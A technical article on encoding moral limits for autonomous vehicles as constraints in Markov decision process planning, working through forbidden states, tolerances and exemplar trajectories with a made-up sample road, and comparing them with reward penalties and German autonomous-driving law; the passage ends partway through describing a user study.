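# Forbidden states, tolerance thresholds and permitted trajectories as moral limits for autonomous vehicles

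## How a moral limit enters a car's driving plan

The software that drives an autonomous vehicle follows a plan, which usually has a simple aim such as reaching the destination quickly. A moral limit is a condition that the plan must also meet, even if the trip takes longer. Engineers can list situations that the car must never enter, cap how far it may neglect its duties, or restrict it to the kinds of driving that an exemplary driver has demonstrated. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) compares these three approaches and tests them in one simulated city. Other designs use minimum distances, ranked lists of rules or caps on the risk of harm.

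The moral choices at issue are mostly ordinary ones, such as what speed a car should pick when it turns onto a road that may have few pedestrians or many. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, argued that this is an ethical decision. A passenger car at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor trailer needs eight, and nobody can predict what everyone nearby will do in that time. Driving at any useful speed therefore involves some risk, and the choice of speed divides that risk between the people in the car and the people around it. Goodall also doubted that traffic law settles such matters. In his example, a branch blocks the lane and there is no oncoming traffic. A reasonable driver crosses the double yellow line, while a car that follows the letter of the law waits until someone clears the branch.

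The worked numbers from here on use a made-up road that is not part of the 2021 study. This *sample road* is 3 miles long and has a limit of 45 mph. The car sees whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (probability 0.2), then picks 35, 45 or 55 mph and holds that speed throughout. The trip takes 308.6 seconds at 35 mph, 240 seconds at 45 mph and 196.4 seconds at 55 mph. Turning and accelerating take no time, and every second of the trip counts equally. A car with no moral limit, whose only aim is to arrive soon, drives at 55 mph whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy.

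### The plan as a linear program

A *state* is a description of the car's situation at one moment, such as its road, its speed and the pedestrian traffic. An *action* is something the car can do in that state, such as turning onto a road or accelerating to a given speed. A *policy* is a plan that assigns an action to every state. It can also assign probabilities to actions, such as a 70% chance of driving at 45 mph in light traffic. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, models a task by listing the states and actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and a number, the *reward*, for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the task is to arrive quickly, the reward for each step is the negative of the time it takes.

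*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the method for solving such models to Bellman's work of the 1950s. Bellman saw that in a best plan, the decisions after the first must be the best ones from the state it led to. A planner can therefore work out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it, without comparing whole sequences of actions. Blackwell added in 1965 that if the number of actions is finite, some best policy always takes the same action in a given state, whatever happened before. This result holds for tasks without side conditions, but not under some moral limits.

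A second way to solve an MDP counts visits. The *occupancy measure* $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, usually discounted, so that later visits count for less. Once a planner has these numbers, the value of the policy is a plain weighted sum, and the search for the best policy becomes a *linear program*: a problem with a linear objective and linear conditions, for which fast standard solvers exist. Write $r(s,a)$ for the expected reward of an action, $d(s)$ for the probability of starting in a state, $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks each later step. The program is

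$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a'}\mu(s',a') = d(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \mu(s,a)\ge 0.$$

The condition requires the car to act in a state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. Without it, the solver could count rewarding visits to the destination without the journey needed to get there. The policy can be recovered from these numbers, since the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is $\mu(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $\mu(s,a')$ over all actions $a'$ in that state. If the sum is zero, the car never visits $s$, so the policy can choose any action there.

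For a task that ends after a fixed number of steps, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) defines the measure without discounting, as the probability of being in a given state and taking a given action at a given step. On the sample road, the measure consists of six numbers, one for each combination of traffic level and speed. The three for light traffic must add up to 0.8 and the three for heavy traffic to 0.2. The solver minimises the sum of the travel times weighted by these numbers, so it assigns 0.8 to 55 mph in light traffic, 0.2 to 55 mph in heavy traffic and zero to the other four combinations.

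Svegliato and his co-authors add the moral limit at this point. They define a *moral principle* as any function that sorts policies into moral and immoral ones, and prove that it can be restated as a condition on the occupancy measure. This condition, the *moral constraint*, becomes an extra line in the program and leaves the other lines unchanged. *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, published in 2020 by the same team of Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, gives the whole program with that line at the bottom. If the constraint is linear in $\mu$, the same solvers still work. All three limits in the 2021 paper are linear, although the team expects that utilitarian or Kantian principles may need nonlinear ones.

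The constraint applies to the whole policy, so the solver can look ahead. Svegliato and colleagues contrast this with an "ethical governor", an older design that checks each action just before the robot carries it out. A governor can block driving at 55 mph when the crowd appears, but it cannot choose a different route ten minutes earlier to avoid the crowd.

### Why the limit stays out of the reward

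A designer could instead leave the program unchanged and use the reward to penalize the car for driving badly. Svegliato and colleagues give two reasons against this. Small changes to a reward can cause large, unforeseen changes in behaviour, and using a single number for both the trip and the ethics means someone must decide, usually without saying so, how many seconds saved would justify frightening a pedestrian.

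The sample road shows a third difficulty. Suppose a designer wants the car to exceed the speed limit on at most six trips in ten, a figure chosen for simple arithmetic rather than as good ethics. The constraint is that the two numbers for 55 mph must add up to no more than 0.6. One best policy then drives at 55 mph with probability 0.6 and at 45 mph otherwise, whatever the traffic, and the average trip takes 213.8 seconds. A penalty for speeding cannot reliably produce the same result. Driving at 55 instead of 45 mph saves 43.6 seconds, so the car always speeds if the penalty is equivalent to less than that and never speeds if it is equivalent to more. At exactly 43.6 seconds, every mixture is equally good, including speeding on every trip, so no penalty singles out the policy of speeding on six trips in ten.

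The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains in general terms why penalties in the reward cannot always replace constraints. Theory supplies an ideal penalty for each constraint, and adding these penalties to the reward gives an ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but the constrained problem sometimes needs a randomised one. In those cases, the solver may return a policy that breaks the constraint or uses less than it allows. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved more broadly that, except in trivial cases, no single reward ranks all policies in the same order as "maximise one quantity, provided that another reaches a threshold".

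The mathematical case against the reward is strong for caps but weak for outright bans. Skalse and Abate themselves note that any single fixed policy that doesn't randomise is optimal under some reward. A large enough penalty can also reproduce a ban. On the sample road, any penalty above 43.6 seconds stops all speeding, and the 2021 model rules out impossible manoeuvres in the same way, by assigning them an infinite duration.

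The better argument for bans is accountability. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, wrote about training neural networks, but their reasoning also applies to driving. A constraint sets a level in units people understand, so anyone can check whether the system meets it. A penalty sets only how much of one goal the system will give up for another. Lowering the penalty relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. They add that penalties are reasonable for soft preferences, which is probably the right way to treat a smooth ride.

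There is also evidence that people write driving rewards badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications in which a system learned to drive from rewards. By their count, 13 rewarded a guess at how to drive well rather than the outcomes that matter. One penalized the car for changing lanes, which would discourage it from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. People who write constraints can also guess wrong, but seven planning experts who tried both methods in the 2021 study did better with the constraint.

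In *morality*, the software library that accompanies the 2021 paper, a programmer builds one object for the task and another for the ethics, then passes both to the solver. In the example, the task object is a small grid with a goal, and the ethics object is a list of squares to avoid. Because the two are separate, the programmer can change the ethics without changing the grid.

Constraints also create problems, one of which is that the best policy may choose actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions autonomous driving as a field where randomised behaviour is hard to defend, since an engineer would have to explain after a crash that the car had chosen the fast option at random. Always taking the most likely action in each state doesn't solve this. With the cap of six in ten, the most likely action is 55 mph, so the car would speed on every trip and break the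 cap. The best deterministic policy that keeps to the cap speeds only when pedestrian traffic is heavy, because heavy traffic makes up 0.2 of trips, which is within the cap, while light traffic makes up 0.8, which exceeds it. This is a perverse way to drive, but it is what the designer asked for, since the cap counted fast trips without considering whether pedestrians were nearby.

The other problem is that the best policy may depend on where the trip starts. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every start, but a constrained MDP may not, so a planner has to solve it again when the start changes. Both problems come from limits on a total added up over the whole trip. If a limit only rules out certain actions in certain states, the planner still has an ordinary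 MDP with fewer actions, and Blackwell's result applies again.

### What a limit costs, and whether a car can keep it

The *price of morality* is how much worse the car does its task under a moral constraint than without one. Svegliato and his co-authors define it as the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best policy that meets the constraint and the value of the best policy overall:

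$$\psi = \lVert V^{\pi^*_\rho} - V^{\pi^*} \rVert_\infty .$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the value of a policy $\pi$ from each state, $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy under the moral principle $\rho$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy without it. The team's 2020 paper describes a robot that crosses a library and has to keep quiet and keep its distance from people. It takes a longer path, which lowers the value by 12.7, or 15.2 percent. For the sample road, it is simpler to measure the average extra time expected at the start of the trip, before the car has seen the traffic. The cap of six in ten then adds 17.5 seconds, or 8.9 percent, to the average of 196.4 seconds.

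A moral limit's effect on task performance includes the delay to a passenger in a hurry, but not the benefit to pedestrians. A small loss in performance therefore doesn't show that the limit is good, since a limit that never changes the car's plan causes no loss.

A moral constraint is *realizable* if at least one policy satisfies it, and some constraints are not. Suppose someone required that the car on the sample road never find itself in heavy pedestrian traffic. The car can't control how many people are out walking, so the probability of heavy traffic stays at 0.2 whatever it does, and the constraint is unrealizable. The solver then reports that the program has no solution. If the limit were instead a penalty in the reward, the solver would return a policy that incurs the penalty, without any warning. The 2021 paper advises developers who find a constraint unrealizable to reconsider the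 moral implications of the system, and to change the model or the limit only if they judge it safe.

A constraint can be realizable without being useful, because the definition requires only that some policy meet it. In the simulated city, a car is allowed to stay where it is, and if it never leaves home it breaks no rule about how to behave on the road.

### The simulated city

The city is a map of named places, such as Home, School and Office, connected by roads. The speed limit is 25 mph on city streets, 45 mph on county roads and 75 mph on highways. On each road the car can drive 10 mph under the limit, at the limit or 10 mph over it, so its possible speeds on a county road are 35, 45 and 55 mph. The sample road is therefore a simplified county road.

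On each leg of a trip, the car turns onto a road, which takes 5 seconds, and then observes the pedestrian traffic, which is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. It accelerates, taking 2 seconds for every 10 mph, and cruises to the next place in a time equal to the distance divided by the speed. Staying at any place other than the destination adds 120 seconds. The reward depends only on time. Svegliato and his colleagues solved three navigation tasks on this map, first without a limit and then under several versions of each kind of limit. The price of morality ranged from about 7 to 94 percent.

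The car observes a road's pedestrian traffic only after turning onto it, so it can adapt its speed to the pedestrians but cannot choose its road based on them. The paper uses the same pair of traffic probabilities for every road, so a 75 mph highway has heavy pedestrian traffic as often as a city street does. The model has no individual pedestrians, other cars or collisions, so "careful" driving means choosing a suitable speed for the traffic and sometimes a suitable route.

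The study put three kinds of limit on this car, each with a name from moral philosophy:

- *Forbidden states* are states that the car must have zero probability of entering, after divine command theory, which holds that an act is right or wrong according to whether a divine entity commands or forbids it.
- A *tolerance* is the largest expected total penalty that the car may run up by neglecting its duties, after the theory of prima facie duties, on which morality consists of several basic duties that can conflict.
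- *Exemplar trajectories* are sequences of states and actions shown by a model driver, and the car may take an action in a state only if one of them contains that pair, after virtue ethics, which judges an act by whether a virtuous person would do it in a similar situation.

A developer can also apply several of these at once by requiring a policy to pass every test. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* instead uses a "Multi-Moral" MDP to combine several theories in one plan, and applies it to the question of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

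Svegliato and his co-authors say that their three frameworks are simplified and that each encodes its theory "in a tractable way that may not capture all nuances". Some of the simplifications are large. For example, divine command theory requires a deity, but in the simulated city a developer lists the forbidden states.

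## Forbidden states in the simulated city

The ban on forbidden states applies to each action separately: whatever state the car is in, the action it picks must have no chance of moving it into any state on the developer's list, written $F$. In the notation of Svegliato and colleagues, a policy $\pi$ passes if

$$\bigwedge_{s\in S,\ f\in F}\bigl(T(s,\pi(s),f)=0\bigr),$$

where the large wedge means that all of these conditions must hold. In the linear program, the rule becomes one extra condition for each combination of state, action and forbidden state:

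$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a)=0 .$$

The value of $T(s,a,f)$ is known in advance. If it is zero, the condition holds whatever the car does. If it is above zero by any amount, $\mu(s,a)$ must be zero, so the car never takes that action in that state. The rule therefore deletes actions and never requires the car to choose at random, whereas a cap might.

Deleting actions in one state can require deleting actions in earlier states. If every action in a state might lead to a forbidden state, the car has no permitted action there. It must therefore never reach that state, so every earlier action that might bring it there has to be deleted too. Svegliato and his co-authors relate the rule to earlier work on "dead ends" in planning.

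The definition covers every state in the model, while the linear form restricts only the states that the car has some chance of visiting. This difference doesn't matter as long as the model is correct about what can happen.

### What the two sets of forbidden states do

Svegliato and colleagues tested two sets of forbidden states. *Hazardous states* are all road states at high speed, which in this city is 10 mph over the limit. *Inconsiderate states* are road states at normal speed with heavy pedestrian traffic. If only hazardous states are forbidden, the car may still drive past a crowd at the speed limit. If both sets are forbidden, it has to drive at 10 mph under the limit whenever pedestrian traffic is heavy.

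On the three navigation tasks, forbidding the hazardous states had a price of morality of 14.55, 15.33 and 20.12 percent. Forbidding the inconsiderate states as well raised the price to 21.13, 22.35 and 27.92 percent, the same as for a car restricted to cautious exemplar trajectories. The increase is less than half the price of forbidding the hazardous states alone, which makes sense because only one road in five has heavy traffic.

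The paper also shows a trip from Home to the Office. With both sets forbidden, the car takes the same route as a car with no limit, following Gray Street to the train station, Service Road to the gas station, and then Sunrise Highway. Only their speeds differ. The car with no limit drives at high speed throughout, while the limited car drives at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic.

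A ban on high speed adds proportionally more time to trips with more city driving. High speed is always 10 mph above normal speed, which is a larger relative difference on slower roads. Dropping from high to normal speed adds 40 percent to the cruising time on a city street, 22 percent on a county road and 13 percent on a highway.

On the sample road, the two sets rule out three of the six combinations of traffic and speed: 55 mph in light traffic, 55 mph in heavy traffic and 45 mph in heavy traffic. The car drives at 45 mph in light traffic and at 35 mph in heavy traffic. The expected time is 0.8 × 240 + 0.2 × 308.6 = 253.7 seconds, 29 percent longer than the 196.4 seconds of a car with no limit.

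Suppose that a street festival raises the probability of heavy traffic from 0.2 to 0.6. The expected time rises to 281.1 seconds, but the policy stays the same and the car never enters a forbidden state. If $p$ is the probability of heavy traffic, the trip takes $240 + 68.6p$ seconds on average, and $p$ has no effect on which speeds the car may use. A developer who misjudges how often crowds appear will get the travel time wrong, but the car will still slow down for every crowd. This is an advantage because the number of pedestrians changes with the hour and the season.

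A list of forbidden states is also easy to publish. Svegliato and colleagues recommend that developers document a system's moral requirements and their limitations. In their example, the owner's manual should mention that a car's ethical framework accounts for pedestrian traffic but not wildlife along the route. A list can forbid only what the states describe. This car's states don't include animals, so a deer at the roadside makes no difference to how it drives.

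### When light traffic can turn heavy

These results all assume that pedestrian traffic stays the same from when the car first detects it until the end of the road. Real pedestrian traffic can change within minutes, for example when a school lets out. Suppose that light pedestrian traffic on the sample road turns heavy partway along with probability $\varepsilon$. The car holds its speed for the whole road, so if it picks 45 mph in light traffic, it has probability $\varepsilon$ of ending up at normal speed in heavy traffic. That state is forbidden, so the rule deletes the action.

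The only speed left is 35 mph, in both light and heavy traffic, and the trip takes 308.6 seconds. The car drives at that speed even when the road is empty and no crowd appears that day.

The car drives the same way whether $\varepsilon$, the chance of a crowd, is one in two or one in a million. If $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, the expected time falls back by 54.9 seconds to 253.7 seconds. This difference depends on whether the developer enters zero or a very small number, and no traffic survey could show which is correct.

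With a penalty instead of a ban, the car responds more gradually to small risks. Driving at 35 instead of 45 mph takes 68.6 seconds longer. If the developer sets a penalty of $P$ seconds for being at normal speed in a crowd, and the chance of a crowd is $\varepsilon$, the car slows down in light traffic only when $\varepsilon P$ is greater than 68.6. With a penalty of 1,000 seconds, this happens once the chance of a crowd passes about 7 percent. To match the ban when the chance is one in a million, the penalty would have to exceed 68.6 million seconds, or about two years of travel time. A large enough penalty can therefore replace a ban only if there is some smallest risk that the car will face, because the penalty needed grows without limit as the risk shrinks towards zero.

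Letting the car brake when the crowd appears doesn't help, because the rule forbids entering the state even briefly. The developer could instead change the list to forbid driving at normal speed in heavy traffic *for more than five seconds*. The state must then include a timer, because an MDP has no other memory of how long the crowd has been there. In the simulated city, the car needs 2 seconds to gain 10 mph, and if it can lose 10 mph about as quickly, it can always slow down within the five seconds.

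With this change, 45 mph is again allowed in light traffic. If traffic that starts light has a 10 percent chance of turning heavy at the midpoint, the expected time is 256.5 seconds, ignoring braking time, compared with 308.6 seconds under the original list. The car must still have zero probability of entering a forbidden state, and it does, but the list now forbids failing to respond to a crowd, which the car can control, rather than meeting one unexpectedly. Safe-distance rules that require a response also work this way.

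The published prices for the city do not measure this problem, because the traffic on each road in the model never changes after the car first observes it. A probability of zero in a model also does not guarantee that an event will never happen on the road. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, have illegally passed stopped school buses.

### Absolute prohibitions and small risks

Moral philosophers know this as a problem for *absolutist* theories, which forbid certain kinds of act whatever the consequences. An absolute prohibition is easy to apply for someone who knows all the facts, but it is much less clear what it requires of someone who doesn't know whether an act is of the forbidden kind.

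Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discussed a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. He is innocent if he has no idea of the danger, but not if he is doing it on purpose, and nobody can be sure which is true. Should a theory that absolutely forbids the intentional killing of an innocent person forbid shooting him?

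If the theory forbids killing anyone who might be innocent, it forbids far too much, because hardly anyone's guilt is ever completely certain, but forbidding only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person would rule out almost nothing. The natural compromise is to forbid killing only when the chance of innocence is above some threshold.

The forbidden-state rule takes the strictest of these positions, with a threshold of zero. Divine command theory doesn't require a zero threshold, because a command not to drive at 45 mph through a crowd leaves open whether one may drive at 45 mph where a crowd might gather. The threshold was a modelling decision, and a developer could raise it to, say, 1 percent by deleting only actions with a higher chance of reaching a forbidden state. On the sample road, the car could then drive at 45 mph in light traffic as long as the chance of a crowd forming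 was no more than 1 percent.

Jackson and Smith objected to thresholds with a case of two skiers. Suppose, for illustration, that shooting a skier is permissible if one is at least 95 percent sure that the skier is guilty, and that one is 96 percent sure about each of two skiers on separate slopes. Each shooting is then permissible. But if the two cases are independent, the chance that both skiers are guilty is only about 92 percent, so shooting both is forbidden. This conflicts with the principle, which many people find obvious, that if one ought to do each of two things, one ought to do both.

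The same thing happens to a car with a threshold. Suppose that on each road there is a 0.5 percent chance that a crowd forms while the car is driving at normal speed. This is below the 1 percent threshold, so the car may drive at normal speed on every road. But over a trip of ten such roads, the chance of entering a forbidden state at least once is 4.9 percent, which is above the threshold.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, And Uncertainty*, defended thresholds against this objection. They argued that moral constraints protect people as individuals. On this view, whether each skier may be shot depends on how likely that skier is to be innocent, and the risk of wronging one shouldn't be added to the risk of wronging the other. The two shootings therefore don't also have to pass the test together.

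This reply works for a car that drives once down each of ten different roads, because the pedestrians on each road are mostly different people, but it doesn't work for a commute. If the car passes the same school every morning with a 0.5 percent chance of meeting a crowd at normal speed, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 200 school days, and the same children bear the risk each time. A threshold for each person would have to count all those mornings together. The planner in the simulated city could not apply such a threshold because its model doesn't represent individual pedestrians.

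A developer who replaces a limit of zero with a higher one therefore has to decide what the new limit applies to, such as a single action, a trip, or a year of exposure for one pedestrian. Once the limit covers a whole trip, it works less like a prohibition and more like a tolerance, an allowance that the car can use up.

### When every option is forbidden

Absolutists usually forbid acts, so a person can normally comply by doing nothing. Doing nothing doesn't guarantee compliance for a car moving at 45 mph, because the car still enters a new state a moment later, and that state may be forbidden.

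In the simulated city, the car always has a permitted speed because neither set includes low speed. If a developer also forbade low speed in heavy traffic, on the grounds that a car should not drive through crowds at all, the car would have a 20 percent chance of having no permitted speed each time it turned onto a road. It could comply only by never leaving home. On the sample road, where the car has to make the trip, the constraint would be unrealizable. Developers could produce this result unintentionally if several groups each added a reasonable ban, since combining bans can only make the list longer.

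The car may also end up in a situation that its model treats as impossible. If the model gives light traffic no chance of turning heavy and a crowd then forms, the car is in a forbidden state. The expected number of visits to that state in the linear program is zero, so the program places no restriction on what the car does next. A plain list of forbidden states also doesn't rank violations. Once the car is in the crowd at 45 mph, staying at 45 and speeding up to 55 are both forbidden, and the list doesn't show that 55 is worse.

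In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of research on law-abiding automated driving, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) write that real driving often involves such conflicts, in which a car cannot satisfy every traffic rule at once. They describe a planner that looks up the rules for the scene around the car and removes every manoeuvre that would break one, such as changing lanes to overtake in a no-passing zone. The planner uses the same method of deleting actions, and it would leave the car waiting behind Goodall's fallen branch.

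German law covers this situation. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) lists what a driverless car's equipment must be able to do, and *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), goes through the list. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a *minimal-risk condition*. It stops in the safest place possible and turns on its hazard lights to protect its passengers and everyone else as much as possible.

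The car must then propose manoeuvres to a *technical supervisor* and send the data needed to judge the situation. The supervisor is a person who can release a manoeuvre or deactivate the car from outside. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor prescribes before carrying it out. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse and go into the minimal-risk condition. At the fallen branch, a car built to this standard would stop and presumably propose crossing the line, and a supervisor who could see that the road was clear could release the manoeuvre.

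These requirements are still current after two rounds of legislative work in 2026. Parliament adopted the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) on 26 March. The federal government's draft of that law (Bundesregierung, 2026) changed section 1e only to let additional kinds of type approval count. The government's August bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would amend other parts of the Act but not section 1e.

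The German provision requires the car to stop when going on *would* break the law, whereas the rule in the simulated city deletes any action that *might* lead to a forbidden state. The Act also treats some violations as worse than others. A person can approve a manoeuvre that the car may not choose for itself, but the car must refuse one that would endanger people. If some harm is unavoidable, the car must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

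The minimal-risk condition also ensures that the car always has a permitted option. The car has to stop in the *safest possible* place, and among the places it can reach, one is always at least as safe as the others. A demand for zero risk might be impossible to meet. A stopped car with its hazard lights on may still cause trouble for other people by blocking a lane, and the rules require its removal from the road without delay. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom asks for a workable reading of that duty, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles.

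## A tolerance for neglected duties in the simulated city

A tolerance limits the total neglect over a whole trip, but not where on the trip it happens. The developer lists the car's *duties*, written $\Delta$, such as driving carefully near pedestrians. A *penalty function* $\phi(\delta,s)$ gives the number of points the car incurs for neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s$. The *tolerance* $\tau$ is the largest total of these points that a policy may incur on average.

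Svegliato and colleagues define this total, the *expected cumulative penalty*, one step at a time:

$$J^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\Bigl[\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')+J^{\pi}(s')\Bigr].$$

Here $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties that the car neglects in state $s'$. The policy picks an action in $s$, and the action leads to $s'$ with some probability. The car incurs the penalties for every duty it neglects there, plus whatever penalties it can expect from $s'$ onwards. A policy passes if the total, averaged over the possible starting states, stays within the tolerance:

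$$\sum_{s}d(s)\,J^{\pi}(s)\le\tau .$$

This is an average over all the ways the trip could go, so any particular trip may exceed it. In the linear program, the rule takes a single extra line:

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')\le\tau .$$

The definition adds up penalties at full value, but the program uses discounted occupancy, so neglect late in the trip counts for less. Each road takes three actions (turning, accelerating and cruising), so with a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty on the seventh road counts for about 40 percent of the same penalty on the first. A policy can therefore meet the limit in the program but exceed it under the definition. The program discounts travel time at the same rate, so neglecting a duty late in the trip has no advantage over neglecting it early, but a long trip can contain more late neglect than the developer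 intended. Modelling the trip as a task that ends at the destination, with no discounting, would remove the mismatch.

### Two duties and three tolerances

The car in the simulated city has two duties, *smooth operation* and *careful operation*. It neglects smooth operation if it drives at low speed in light pedestrian traffic. It neglects careful operation if it drives at high speed in any traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic. The penalty is low for neglecting smooth operation and high for neglecting careful operation, and both vary with the traffic.

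These two duties never conflict, because normal speed satisfies both in light traffic and low speed satisfies both in heavy traffic. Driving slowly on an empty road takes longer and is also penalized, so a plan that minimizes travel time already avoids it, and the duty of smooth operation doesn't affect the plan. The tolerance in this city therefore trades careful driving against travel time.

With a tolerance of zero, the car would have to drive exactly as it does when both sets of forbidden states apply, at a price of morality of 21.13 percent on the first task. Svegliato and colleagues tested three higher tolerances, with these prices:

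| Tolerance | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |

On the first task, raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 reduces the added travel time by 5.06 percentage points, while the next two steps reduce it by 4.11 and 4.05. The reductions also shrink on the other two tasks. This is expected from a linear program, since the solver uses the first points of tolerance where they save the most time and later points where they save less.

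On the trip from Home to the Office, the car with a tolerance of 9 takes the same route as a car with no limit, and it neglects its duties only on the first road, Gray Street. There it drives at normal speed in heavy traffic and chooses at random between normal and high speed in light traffic.

The paper describes the penalties only as low and high, but this pattern gives a clue to their size. The car can neglect careful operation at most once on Gray Street, and on some trips it doesn't neglect it at all. If that uses up 9 points on average, at least one penalty must be larger than 9, and a tolerance of 9 amounts to less than one neglected duty per trip.

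A tolerance also depends on what counts as a trip. If the passenger stops at the grocery store on the way to the Office and the car plans each part separately, it gets the full allowance twice. A long trip over many roads gets the same allowance as a short one, which may partly explain why the price on the third task stays high.

### The sample road with a tolerance of 1

The penalties for the sample road are invented, like the road itself:

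| Pedestrian traffic | Speed | Trip time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 35 mph | 308.6 s | 1 |
| Light | 45 mph | 240.0 s | 0 |
| Light | 55 mph | 196.4 s | 2 |
| Heavy | 35 mph | 308.6 s | 0 |
| Heavy | 45 mph | 240.0 s | 3 |
| Heavy | 55 mph | 196.4 s | 10 |

A car that neglects no duties takes 253.7 seconds on average. With a tolerance of 1, the solver can shorten this time by looking for the neglect that saves the most time per penalty point. Driving at 45 instead of 35 mph in heavy traffic saves 68.6 seconds for 3 points, or 22.9 seconds per point. Driving at 55 instead of 45 mph in light traffic saves 43.6 seconds for 2 points, or 21.8 seconds per point.

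The solver therefore uses the tolerance in heavy traffic first. The car drives at 45 mph through every crowd, which uses an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points per trip. The remaining 0.4 points allow it to drive at 55 mph on 20 percent of all trips, or a quarter of the trips in light traffic. The average trip takes 231.3 seconds, which is 18 percent longer than with no limit. Under the two sets of forbidden states, it is 29 percent longer.

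Few people would call the car's driving careful. The penalty for passing a crowd at 45 mph is higher than the penalty for speeding on an empty road, yet the car passes the crowd at 45 mph on every crowded trip and speeds on only a quarter of the others. This happens because crowds are rare and slowing down for them takes a long time.

If the developer raises the penalty for 45 mph in heavy traffic from 3 to 4, the time saved there falls to 17.1 seconds per penalty point, and the car neglects its duty only in light traffic. It now slows to 35 mph for every crowd and drives at 55 mph on five light-traffic trips in eight. The average time rises only from 231.3 to 231.9 seconds. The switch happens at a penalty of about 3.14, so a developer choosing between 3.1 and 3.2 is deciding, perhaps unknowingly, whether the car ever slows down for pedestrians.

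A designer who dislikes the random choice can ask for the best plan without one. With the original penalties, the car then drives at 45 mph on every trip, regardless of pedestrian traffic. This plan still passes, using 0.6 of the 1 point available.

### When crowds are more common than expected

Suppose the street festival raises the probability of heavy traffic from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car keeps its original plan. It drives at 45 mph through crowds on 0.6 of its trips and speeds on a quarter of the rest. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, twice the tolerance. Because the car carries out the same plan as before, an operator would notice the excess only by counting crowds over many trips. The reliability of a tolerance, unlike that of a list of forbidden states, depends on how accurately the developer estimates the traffic.

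Replanning with the correct probability brings the expected penalty back to 1. The solver still applies the allowance to speeding in heavy traffic first, because that saves more time per penalty point, and this time it uses the whole allowance there. The car passes crowds at 45 mph on a third of all trips, up from a fifth before the festival. It no longer speeds in light traffic, and the average trip takes 258.3 seconds.

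This is an improvement per crowd but not per trip. The car now passes 56 percent of crowds at 45 mph, down from all of them. But three times as many trips are crowded, so the number of crowds it passes too fast rises from 20 to 33 in every 100 trips. The tolerance caps the total penalty per trip and has no separate cap for the duty that matters most. A developer could add one, such as a rule that the car may pass at most one crowd in ten at more than 35 mph. That condition is also linear in the occupancy measure, and a policy that meets it at one level of traffic meets it at any other.

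A tolerance works better than a ban when traffic can change. Suppose again that light traffic may turn heavy partway through the trip, this time with probability 0.1, while the car holds its speed. The ban then forces the car down to 35 mph on every trip. With a tolerance of 1, the car still drives at 45 mph on most trips. The risk of meeting a crowd at that speed adds 0.3 points to each light-traffic trip, and speeding becomes less worthwhile because the car may end up at 55 mph among pedestrians. The car therefore cuts its speeding from 25 to about 7 percent of light-traffic trips, and the average time rises from 231.3 to 237.4 seconds. A one-in-a-million chance of heavy traffic would barely change the plan.

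### Setting the same limit through the reward

Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether developers find it easier to write duties or to edit the reward. The seven participants were planning and robotics experts with experience of MDPs but not of ethics. They received a set of moral requirements and a finished model of a car that drives to the Office from anywhere in the city. The car should drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average, and it should never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. The experts did two tasks in random order. In one they enforced the requirements by changing the reward, and in the other by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance.

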